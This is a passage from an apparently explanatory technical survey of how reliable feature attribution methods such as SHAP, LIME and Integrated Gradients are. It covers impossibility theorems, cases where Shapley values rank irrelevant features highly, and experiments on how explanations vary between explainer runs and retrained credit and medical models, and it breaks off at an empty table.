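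Hentschel sets out several limits. The marginal rule still runs the model on combinations that may never occur, even if each row is realistic. If few people have predictions near the chosen level, the lender has to widen the window and should report how far the background's average is from its target. Retraining the model changes the predictions and so may change the rows. The attributions can also be misread. In the example with $(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, using the full population as background gives each feature an average attribution of zero. Hentschel's rows gave averages of 0.62 and −0.56, because people whose predictions are near 2 tend to have a high $x_2$. A reader could take the −0.56 to mean that $x_2$ usually lowers predictions, when it reflects only the choice of comparison group.

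Fixing the reference prediction doesn't determine the split between features, either. In the example with income and payment record, (0,1) and (1,0) both have a prediction of 0, so they are equally neutral, and Hentschel's rule can only keep them in the proportion found in the data. For the same applicant and model, a lender whose records include more people without a steady income will report income as the main reason, while a lender with more people who have missed payments will report the payment record.

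## Theorems on what an exact attribution can and cannot tell

Suppose a lender has fixed the background rows, chosen the marginal rule and evaluated every coalition, so that its attributions have no estimation error. An applicant whose savings have an attribution of −0.1 wants to know whether saving more would raise her score, and many users would infer the answer from the attribution's sign. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without a limit on the model's complexity, even exact attributions from SHAP or Integrated Gradients are not guaranteed to answer such questions better than random guessing.

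A model with a single input $x$ is enough to show why. Suppose a person is at $x=0$ and the background is spread evenly from −1 to 1. With only one feature, additivity fixes the attribution at $f(0)$ minus the average of $f$ over the background. The models $f=x$, $f=-x$ and $f=0$ all return 0 at $x=0$ and average 0 over the background, so each gets an attribution of 0. But raising $x$ increases the output of the first model, lowers the output of the second and doesn't change the output of the third. Knowing the prediction doesn't help tell them apart, since it is 0 in each case.

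People do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns what happens to the output when one feature moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value and the others stay put. The user has two possibilities in mind, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. She looks at the attribution $\phi$ and decides by some rule, which may involve chance. Let $h(\phi)$ be the probability that she decides on "falls". Her rule then has two scores:

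$$\text{specificity}=\min_{f\ \text{rises}}\bigl[1-h(\phi(f))\bigr],\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\min_{f\ \text{falls}}h(\phi(f))$$

Specificity is the probability that a user correctly recognises a rising model, and sensitivity is the same probability for a falling one, both in the worst case over all models in the class. A user who ignores the attribution and says "falls" with probability $\tau$ has sensitivity $\tau$ and specificity $1-\tau$, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can achieve a higher sum.

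Bilodeau and colleagues call additivity "completeness". Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the marginal rule have both properties. The proof does not cover the conditional rule, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

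1. The feature can take values on an interval that extends beyond the neighbourhood of size $\delta$, and the background has some values in the part of the interval outside the neighbourhood. One training row there is enough.
2. The class of possible models includes functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the neighbourhood and continue in straight lines outside it. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which compute piecewise linear functions, satisfy this at moderate sizes.

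The proof uses the fact that the attribution depends on the model's average over the whole background, most of which may be far from the person. In the example with $\delta=0.2$, the model can follow $f(x)=x$ between −0.2 and 0.2, stay at −0.2 to the left, and continue from 0.2 with slope $\beta$ to the right. Its average over the background is $0.16\beta$, so the attribution at $x=0$ is $-0.16\beta$. A slope of −6.25 gives an attribution of 1, and a slope of 6.25 gives −1. Changing $\beta$ can therefore produce any attribution without changing how the model behaves near $x=0$, which is what the user is asking about.

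Some rising model and some falling model therefore both have an attribution of 0. The user's rule must treat them alike, so it correctly identifies the rising one with probability $1-h(0)$ and the falling one with probability $h(0)$. Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case rates, so they can't exceed these two probabilities, and their sum is at most 1. Adding features doesn't change this bound, because the constructed models can ignore the extra features, which then have attributions of zero.

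With $\beta=6.25$, the attribution of −1 is still correct because the person's prediction is 1 below the average, but she can't infer from it which way the output would move.

### Results for simple polynomials and trained networks

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. They took the models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $n$ fixed at 2 or more and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explained them at $x=1$ against a background in which $x^n$ averages between 1/2 and 1. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models. For example, with $n=2$, $a=1$ and a background in which $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 0.64, the slope at $x=1$ is +1 but the attribution is −0.64. The proof requires $x$ to average 0 over the background, but the stated result omits this condition.

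They then tested real networks on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, *E. coli* proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test examples. To find the true answers, they made 20 copies of each example with one feature moved by up to 10 percent of its range, and ran the network on them.

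One task was recourse, or advice on how to get a better outcome. The attribution had to indicate whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. The other task was to detect spurious features, which the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The size of the attribution had to indicate whether changing the feature had an unusually large effect on the output. The researchers tried 40 cut-offs for the attribution and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms.

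| Method | Tabular data | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Close to guessing in almost all tests | Close to guessing |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | Close to guessing, generally the worse baseline | Close to guessing |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of each feature's minimum | Often close to guessing, generally the better baseline | Close to guessing |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME | Much better than guessing on some tasks, no better on others | Close to guessing |

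SmoothGrad averages the gradient over small random variations of the input. The version of LIME in this test also sampled close to the input, unlike the library's default for tables, so its better results may not hold for the default. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simple enough for a slope to describe them well.

The experiment makes SHAP look somewhat worse on recourse than necessary. For a linear model, the attribution is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, so a test that uses only its sign gets the direction of the slope wrong for everyone below the average. A user who knew the average could instead divide by $x_i-\mu_i$ and get the slope exactly. Integrated Gradients may have done better with the minimum as its baseline because nobody's value lies below the minimum. The experiment also includes some estimation error, since SHAP used 500 sampled coalitions and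 100 background rows on the tabular data. The theorem avoids both problems because it allows the user to apply any rule to an exact attribution.

### Where the theorem does not apply

Linear models violate the second assumption, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that every method they tested recovers a linear model's behaviour exactly. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, this holds only when the input differs from the background average. The linear models $x$, $-x$ and 0 all get an attribution of 0 at the average, $x=0$, so they can't be told apart there. At $x=0.5$ they get 0.5, −0.5 and 0.

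Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, since they don't depend on a background. At $x=0$ the three models have gradients of 1, −1 and 0. How small the change must be depends on how sharply the model curves, which can't be determined from the gradient. An applicant thinking of doubling her savings may be far outside the range where the gradient is reliable.

The remaining option is to query the model directly. To find out what an extra $1,000 in savings would do to an applicant's score, the lender can run the model once with her savings raised by that amount. Checking that a feature has no effect anywhere in a range takes more runs. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 or more somewhere in a range of width 0.05. If such a change exists, the feature has some effect in at least a fifth of the range,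 so 11 random queries will detect an effect with a probability of over 90 percent.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries would be enough for ten pixels of a watermark if the largest effect lies well inside the range. If it lies in a corner, where all ten pixels have moved as far as they can, the same argument gives about 22 million. They also prove that no other way of choosing the queries avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

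### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared exact Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. The definition uses sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It counts only minimal sets, where dropping any feature would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise. They showed that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a similar result about correlated features.

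*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a counterexample that uses a regression tree with only two features. The tree returns 1 whenever $x_1=1$. If $x_1=0$, it returns −0.5 for $x_2=0$ and 1.5 for $x_2=1$. The input to be explained is (1,1), and all four combinations are equally common in the background.

| Features present | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 |
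| $x_1$ only | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

When $x_1=1$, the output is 1 whatever the value of $x_2$, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. But $x_1$ raises the average by 0.25 if it joins first and lowers it by 0.25 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. The feature $x_2$ adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.25, the entire difference between the prediction and the average. Someone who used the attribution to choose which feature to change would choose $x_2$, and the prediction would stay at 1.

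The exact cancellation depends on the background. With the single background row (0,1), $x_1$ gets −0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0, which matches their relevance. But a user who doesn't know how the model works can't tell that this row is the right one.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for every number of variables from four up, there are Boolean functions (functions with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs) for which Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Later examples of this problem include models with continuous outputs.

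One can object that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, reply that the smallest sets of changes that alter a prediction never include an irrelevant feature. This is a good argument against using Shapley values to find ways to change a prediction. It is weaker against using them to compare a prediction with the average, because in the example people with $x_2=1$ do have higher outputs on average. Relevance also ignores the size of a feature's effect. If a linear model's output must be preserved exactly, a feature with a weight of 0.0001 is as relevant as one with a weight of 10.

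### Repairing the value function

Huang and Marques-Silva at first called Shapley values inadequate for explanation, but their later work with Létoffé puts the blame on the coalition values. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to that choice. The proposed repair replaces the average output of a coalition with a yes-or-no value:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the values of the features in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

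In the two-feature example, the coalitions $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_1,x_2\}$ have value 1 and the others have value 0. The Shapley formula then gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Létoffé and colleagues proved that, with this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

The repair loses much of what people use SHAP for. No score is negative, so the scores don't show whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. They always add up to 1, whatever the gap between the prediction and the average. For numerical outputs, the user also has to decide how large a difference counts as a change. If differences of up to 0.5 don't count in the example, $x_2=1$ alone also guarantees the prediction, since the output can only be 1 or 1.5, and the scores become 1/2 each.

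Létoffé and colleagues also proved that computing these scores exactly is NP-hard even for some classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly, so an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist. Their software, nuSHAP, estimates the scores from random samples. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only against a finite set of rows, so a feature may look irrelevant because the row that would show its relevance is missing.

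Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compared the top five features from SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tabular datasets and MNIST. They scored agreement from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. With features ordered by the size of their SHAP values, average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.84 on the tabular datasets and was 0 on MNIST. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which seems too strong for the datasets with the highest agreement. Low agreement also doesn't show that SHAP computed its own target badly, because nuSHAP has a different target.

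### From the worst case to typical models

A counterexample refutes a guarantee without showing how often it fails. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, counted failures across all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables. In 61.7 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. But each function has 16 inputs, and across all functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for only 10 percent of inputs and ranks first for 0.16 percent. Even these lower figures aren't error rates for credit models, because the count weights every possible function equally, including many that look like random tables and that no lender would get by training on real data.

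Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on networks trained in the ordinary way. SHAP's poor results there suggest that the theorem matters in practice, not only for contrived functions. But eight datasets and two tasks can't establish how often attributions would mislead users of a bank's or a hospital's model, particularly since the models for tabular data were simple enough for local methods to do well on some tasks.

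Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, worked out what a user would have to know about a model to learn something from its explanations. They start with all the functions the model could be, given its prediction for one person, and remove those that would have produced a different explanation. An explanation is informative if the remaining functions are less complex as a group than the original set, which they measure by how well each group can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if the slopes and curvature are known to be small.

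The user therefore has to know in advance how simple the model is, because the attribution doesn't reveal it. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust their models are, or confirm that an explanation holds for a whole region around the person. For example, a lender could publish the depth of its decision trees or a limit on how fast its score can change.

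## Experiments that rerun the explainer on an unchanged model

Few users have exact attributions, so they need to know how much their estimates vary by chance. Researchers test this by running the explainer several times on the same model and input. Since neither the model nor its prediction changes, any differences between runs can only come from the explainer's random draws. The test doesn't require knowing the correct attributions, and anyone who can run the explainer can do it.

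The result depends on which random draws the researcher makes anew in each run. SHAP can draw both background rows and coalitions at random, and an experiment that keeps the same background rows can't detect the variation that new rows would cause. The result also depends on how the researcher compares the attributions, because the same runs can look almost identical by one measure and very different by another.

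### Early tests of LIME and SHAP

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, identified three sources of uncertainty in LIME. Its random variations of the input differ from run to run, the result depends on settings such as how widely the variations spread, and the explanations look more sensible for some inputs than for others. Only the first causes estimation error. Changing the spread changes what LIME is estimating, and an explanation that looks senseless may correctly describe a model that relies on irrelevant features. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on each of two newsgroup posts that a classifier had sorted into electronics or cryptography. For one post, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For the other, it chose words that had little to do with either subject.

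In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) focused on the random variations. They trained a random forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data, picked one test case at random, and had LIME select the five most important features 100 times, using 1,000 variations per run. Only three features made the list consistently, and their order changed between runs. A single case can't show how common this is. The library's default of 5,000 variations would also cut the sampling error by a factor of about 2.2.

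The way LIME selected features in this test added to the problem. It built the list one feature at a time, always taking the feature most strongly correlated with whatever the earlier ones left unexplained. When two candidates are nearly tied, the random draw decides between them, and the choice affects every later step. The modified version, S-LIME, tests at each step whether the winning feature would probably win again with new variations. If the test fails, the software raises the number of variations from $n$ to

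$$n'=n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2$$

where $z_p$ is the z-score of the current lead and $z_\alpha$ is the one required. If the lead has a p-value of 0.16 and the user requires 0.05, 1,000 variations become about 2,700. The software also needs an upper limit, because two equally important features might never pass the test.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, trained a small neural network on intensive care records to predict which patients would die in hospital. They then used SHAP to explain its predictions for 13,476 admissions, with 100 random sets of background rows at each of several sizes. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the total variance of the attributions by a factor of about 13, slightly more than the tenfold reduction expected from ten times as many rows.

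The rankings improved less. Yuan and colleagues ranked 21 variables by their total absolute attribution over all patients, split each ranking into quarters, and compared every pair of rankings on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap between the variables in matching quarters rose from 0.868 to 0.924, while agreement on the exact order of neighbouring variables rose from 0.432 to 0.644. Variables in the middle of the ranking were the least stable. Summing over thousands of patients doesn't remove the instability, because all patients in a run share the same background rows, so an unlucky draw affects all their attributions at once.

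### Five runs of SHAP on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues ran a broader test on individual predictions. Their four datasets were German Credit, a small diabetes dataset, census survey data on incomes in Virginia, and Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 borrowers of whom 6.7 percent fell seriously behind on payments. On each dataset they trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which adds up many small trees), a standard neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network that adapts the design behind language models to tables. They ran SHAP five times on every person in a test set, with 100 new background rows each time, as is common in SHAP's own tutorials. This gave ten pairs of runs to compare for each person.

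Running SHAP on the 9,000 test borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit dataset once took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. A lender could easily rerun it for one refused applicant, but rerunning it for all customers would take a lot of computing time.

Hwang and colleagues measured disagreement in several ways. The simplest was the Euclidean distance between two lists of attributions, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Top-3 Jaccard distance compares only the sets $A$ and $B$ of the three features with the largest absolute attributions in each run:

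$$D=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

It is 0 if the two sets are the same, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do. It ignores the order within the three. They also used rank-biased overlap, which compares the full rankings but gives more weight to the top ranks.

To judge whether a distance was large, they calculated the distances that random processes would produce. For Euclidean distance, the reference is the typical distance between two random divisions of a total attribution of 0.4 among the features. For rankings, the random process shuffles a fixed order, and each additional pair of features in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a factor between 0.3 and 0.5. In each case, the threshold is the lowest value over a range of plausible settings.

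The share of comparisons beyond the reference rounded to 0 percent for every dataset and model when measured by Euclidean distance, but it was between 24 and 49 percent for FT-Transformer when measured by top-3 Jaccard distance. The table gives FT-Transformer's results with random background rows.

| Dataset | Features | Top-3 set differs between two runs | Leading feature differs between two runs | Leading feature differs somewhere in five runs |
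|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4% | 8% of people |
| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 6% | 11% of people |
| Virginia incomes | 8 | 24% | – | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% | 43% | 68% of people |

The contrast between the two measures is partly due to their thresholds. In every dataset, the top-3 threshold is lower than the smallest possible change, 0.5 (for German Credit it is about 0.3), so "beyond the reference" only means that at least one of the three features changed. The Euclidean threshold is much harder to exceed. For Give Me Some Credit, it is about 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points of predicted risk. Few people in that dataset are bad borrowers, so most attributions are probably too small to move that far. Hwang and colleagues describe their thresholds as yardsticks, not significance tests, and the top-3 figures are best read as how often the top three features changed.

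Even so, the changes on Give Me Some Credit are serious. The feature with the largest average attribution ranked first in only 70 percent of individual runs, compared with 96 to 97 percent on German Credit and Diabetes, so most of the disagreement on those two datasets was about second, third and fourth place. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs had different top features 43 percent of the time, and for two thirds of the borrowers, the top feature was not the same in all five runs.

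### Background rows, coalitions and seeds

Hwang and colleagues warn that their random seed controls which background rows are drawn but not always which coalitions. For datasets with up to ten features, their budget of 1,024 coalitions covers every possible one, so the problem mainly concerns German Credit, where KernelSHAP sampled 1,024 out of 65,536. They also tested PermutationSHAP, another version of SHAP, and got similar results, but they could not confirm that the seed fully controlled that method either.

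Using the whole training set as background removes the random draw of rows, which helps separate its effect from that of sampling coalitions. On Diabetes, this reduced the top-3 changes to about zero, as expected when every coalition is included. On German Credit, the two neural networks still showed changes in about 9 to 13 percent of comparisons, which suggests that sampling coalitions caused them. On Give Me Some Credit, the rate for FT-Transformer fell from 49 percent with 100 background rows to 19 percent with 1,600. But at intermediate sizes, adding rows did not always reduce disagreement.

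Sampling coalitions becomes a bigger problem when there are many features. Hwang and colleagues also tested a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, where KernelSHAP kept ten features per explanation. Two runs on the same patient typically had about half of their ten features in common, and the set of top three features differed in roughly 80 percent of comparisons.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) got a more favourable result for SHAP in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, probably because they used a shared background dataset. They ran SHAP and LIME 50 times each on 50 test cases from each of four datasets. On two of these, one of them a diabetes dataset, SHAP returned almost identical numbers every time. They then counted how many features at the top of each list had values that stayed clearly apart over the 50 runs. With random forests, SHAP's count was at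 least as high as LIME's for every test case on those two datasets, and for 74 and 96 percent of test cases on the other two.

Their standard for "clearly apart" is fairly strict. If the values are normally distributed with equal spread, the averages of two features must differ by at least 2.7 standard deviations to meet it. At that minimum, if the errors are independent, a single run has about a 3 percent chance of putting the two features in the wrong order.

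A lender that reuses one background file will see the kind of stability that Conti and colleagues found. But if the lender chose the file's 100 rows at random, that draw influenced every explanation, and rerunning SHAP with the same file will never show by how much. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, argue more generally that claims about stability are invalid unless researchers check them with several attribution methods. That is reasonable for claims about how stable a model's explanations are in general, but a lender that uses only one explainer mostly needs to know how much that explainer's results vary with new random draws.

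### Stable backgrounds and confident predictions

Cluster averages hardly change between runs, but using them as the background instead of random rows can take explanations further from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that the top-3 set differed from the full-data one in 89 percent of comparisons with cluster averages, but in only 6 percent with random rows. The comparison is less clean for neural networks, because their sampled and full-data explanations came from separate runs and sometimes added up to predictions that differed, by as much as 0.22 for FT-Transformer. The background may therefore not explain the whole gap.

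Compress Then Explain, which picks real rows that represent the full data as closely as possible, reduced how often the leading feature differed between two runs from 43 to 32 percent for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit. But on German Credit and Diabetes, it gave slightly higher rates than random rows. The conditional rule did not remove the variation either. In a separate test on Diabetes, the leading feature differed in 5 percent of pairs of runs under the conditional rule and 7 percent under the marginal one.

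Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of confident predictions (above 90 or below 10 percent) with explanations of uncertain ones (between 40 and 60 percent). Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on Give Me Some Credit, several models showed at least as much variation for the confident ones. This may be because the attributions behind those confident predictions are small and close together, so that minor errors change their order, but Hwang and colleagues did not measure the gaps for individual people.

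The prediction for the refused loan applicant was confident, with a 94 percent probability that she was a bad risk. Yet no two of the five runs produced the same set of top three features. The attribution for her existing credit lines ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from second to eleventh. But she is an extreme case. For the median applicant in German Credit, three features each appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

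### Comparing a change with the noise

To tell whether a change in attribution is larger than random variation, a researcher can run the explainer twice under identical conditions and use the difference between the two results as a noise floor. Patel did this in the experiment that rounded people's ages into bins before a fixed random forest received them. Rerunning the explainer on unbinned ages changed the attribution of age by a median of 0.0004 for SHAP and 0.0023 for LIME. The table shows the median change after binning as a multiple of these values.

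| Binning of age | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bins of equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 bins of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 bins of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 bins with equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5 bins with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 bins with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

SHAP's attribution changed by more than the noise floor in all six cases, but LIME's did so in only two. When Patel expressed the attributions as shares of their total, only one of LIME's changes exceeded the noise floor. Without the noise floor, all six of LIME's changes would have looked like effects of binning.

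Binning may have changed LIME's attributions despite LIME's low figures. For each comparison, Patel used the same random draws before and after binning, which cancels much of the noise, whereas the noise floor comes from different draws. A figure below 1 means that a user who ran LIME once before binning and once after, with different seeds, could not distinguish the effect from chance. Binning changes the model's input, so SHAP's high figures do not show that SHAP is unreliable.

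The noise floor covers only the sources of randomness that change between runs. Patel's seeds controlled the sampled coalitions and LIME's variations, but apparently not the choice of SHAP's 40 background rows. If so, drawing new rows would raise SHAP's noise floor, and results that were only a small multiple of the old floor, such as 2.4 times, might not exceed the new one.

Patel measured how much the rankings moved with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. For 12 features, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.993, and three separate swaps lower it to 0.979, the lowest median in any condition. The median overlap between the top-3 sets was complete in every condition. For LIME, two runs on unbinned ages agreed less (0.944) than explanations before and after binning with the same seed.

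Hwang and colleagues found small changes in the numbers that altered the rankings, while Patel found large changes in one number that left the rankings almost intact. Both are possible because Euclidean distance depends on how much the attributions change, whereas a ranking depends only on their order. For example, if the third and fourth features have attributions of 0.050 and 0.049 in one run and swap values in the next, the Euclidean distance is 0.0014, but the top-3 Jaccard distance is 0.5. If every attribution halves instead, the Euclidean distance can be large even though the ranking stays the same.

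The right measure depends on how people use the explanation. A lender that sends applicants their top three reasons should check whether those three change, while an auditor who reports that age accounts for a tenth of a score should check whether that share changes. The number of features compared also matters. On German Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that the set of top two features changed in 14 percent of comparisons and the set of top five in 46 percent, averaged over four ways of choosing the background. LIME's own measure of fit can't replace these checks, because in Patel's experiment its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 whether or not the attributions had changed.

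### Tests that change the input slightly

A related experiment is to keep the model fixed but change the input slightly. In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) use several random seeds to generate realistic counterfactuals for each person, remove duplicates and keep the nearest ones. They then measure how far each feature's SHAP attribution shifts between the person and these counterfactuals. All explanations use the same background rows, so changes in the background can't cause the shifts. They apply the test to logistic regression, neural networks and several kinds of decision trees on four datasets common in fairness research, and compare how stable the explanations are between groups of people.

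Such a comparison could reveal that one group gets less dependable reasons than another, which an average over everyone would hide. But a shift here can be correct. A counterfactual by definition gets a different outcome from the model, so additive attributions have to change with it. Käsbohrer and colleagues explain the log-odds, and on that scale a logistic regression is linear. If one of its features changes by $\Delta x_i$, that feature's exact marginal attribution must change by $\beta_i\,\Delta x_i$, so an explainer that showed no shift would be wrong. For more complicated models, a user can't tell from the size of the shift alone whether the explainer is fragile or the model really treats the two people differently.

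### Consistent attributions that are wrong

Rerunning an explainer reveals only errors that differ from run to run, so even a completely unfaithful method can get a perfect stability score, as Conti and colleagues point out. An accurate method can also score badly if two features matter almost equally.

Zhang and colleagues found that LIME repeated the same kind of error across runs on synthetic data. A decision tree split the data into six regions using the first three of eight features, and each region had its own rule for the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point in each region. In three of the regions, LIME mostly picked the features that separate the regions, even though other features determined the label there. More runs would not have corrected this. In one of these regions, they reduced the spread of the variations LIME generates around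 the point to a tenth of its original value, and LIME then found the three features that mattered locally.

The same researchers relied on consistency themselves when they studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. They had no access to the tool, so they trained a random forest to imitate its ratings and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants rated high risk. LIME regularly selected juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. Zhang and colleagues considered these explanations trustworthy because the list hardly varied between runs and was the same for both defendants. But the results would have been just as consistent if LIME's settings favoured those five features for every defendant, whether or not the forest relied on race in these two cases.

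## Experiments that retrain the model or switch the method

Drawing more samples makes attributions agree only if the model and the explainer stay the same. If a lender retrains its model or an analyst replaces SHAP with LIME, an applicant can receive different reasons even if neither explanation contains estimation error.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Strong correlations between features are a common cause of model multiplicity. Suppose a repayment score is the sum of a person's income and credit limit, both in standard deviations from the average, plus random noise with a variance of 4. The two features have a correlation of 0.98. One model predicts the score as twice the income and ignores the credit limit, and another predicts it as twice the credit limit and ignores income. Each explains 49.2 percent of the variation in the score, compared with 49.7 percent for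 the best possible model.

For a person one standard deviation above average on both features, both models predict 2. With the whole population as background, SHAP attributes 2 to income and 0 to credit limit under the first model, and 0 to income and 2 to credit limit under the second. Both attributions are correct because the two models use different features.

In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads turned this observation into a theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* deals with rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as their average absolute SHAP value over many people. It defines three properties:

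- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This is a different property from additivity.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two of the possible models order a pair of features differently. Suppose income has the larger attribution in model A and credit limit has the larger one in model B. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for model B. But a ranking faithful to model B must put credit limit first, a contradiction. Caraker and his co-authors checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The checked version assumes only that two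 such models exist.

Equally accurate models that rank two features in opposite orders exist whenever those features are interchangeable in the data. If income and credit limit are interchangeable, swapping their roles in any model that relies more on income gives an equally accurate model that relies more on credit limit. If the training procedure treats the features alike, it is equally likely to produce either model, so any fixed ranking of the two features is wrong half the time.

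### How often retraining changes the ranking

The proof's practical importance depends on how often real data contain such pairs. *The Attribution Impossibility* examines 50 XGBoost models trained on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. Two measures of tumour cell size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance reversed about 48 percent of the time. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 changed places only 2 percent of the time because one was clearly more important. High correlation alone therefore doesn't make the order unstable. In data from LendingClub, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order remained stable.

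Some of the variation in the breast cancer experiment came from the data, since each model had its own split into training and test sets. Of the 435 pairs, 162 were unstable, meaning their order reversed more than 10 percent of the time. When the researchers kept the data fixed and varied only the seed, the number fell to 102. XGBoost is random only if it samples rows or columns during training. Without that sampling, all 50 models gave identical rankings, but training them on different subsets of the rows brought the instability back.

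The same paper surveys 77 public datasets. For each, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if at least one such pair had a reversal rate above 10 percent, meaning that at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about the pair's order. They found that 52 datasets (68 percent) were unstable. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for larger ones.

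The 68 percent is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair of features, not the share of rankings that are unreliable. The pair can be near the bottom of the list, and a dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs. The researchers call the figure a lower bound because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair that is truly unstable. But the test can also count a stable pair as unstable by chance. A pair whose order reverses 5 percent of the time has about an 8 percent chance of crossing the threshold. With 20 such pairs and independent errors, at least one would cross it 79 percent of the time. In a check on eight of the datasets, 50 to 75 percent were unstable, depending on the training settings.

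To test whether the explainer could be responsible for the instability, the researchers also kept one neural network fixed and reran KernelSHAP 20 times with new background rows. The share of unstable breast cancer pairs was 11 percent with 50 rows and 4 percent with 200, compared with 87 percent across 20 retrained networks. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between the networks, which SHAP correctly reflected.

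### What retraining does to one person's explanation

Rankings over a whole dataset are a poor guide to the reasons an individual applicant would receive. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) tested individual explanations on two credit datasets and one of car insurance claims. For each dataset, they trained 100 copies of the best neural network or regression model they had found, varying only the random seed. They also collected the best 3 percent of 1,224 models of several types and settings. They then compared the SHAP attributions for 1,000 people between every pair of models in each group.

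The table shows how often the top three features differed between two models, either because the set of features changed or because one of them changed sign. A contradiction means that a feature in the top three of either model raised the predicted risk in one and lowered it in the other.

| Dataset | Top three differ, new seed only | Contradiction, new seed only | Top three differ, best models of any type | Contradiction, best models of any type |
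|---|---|---|---|---|
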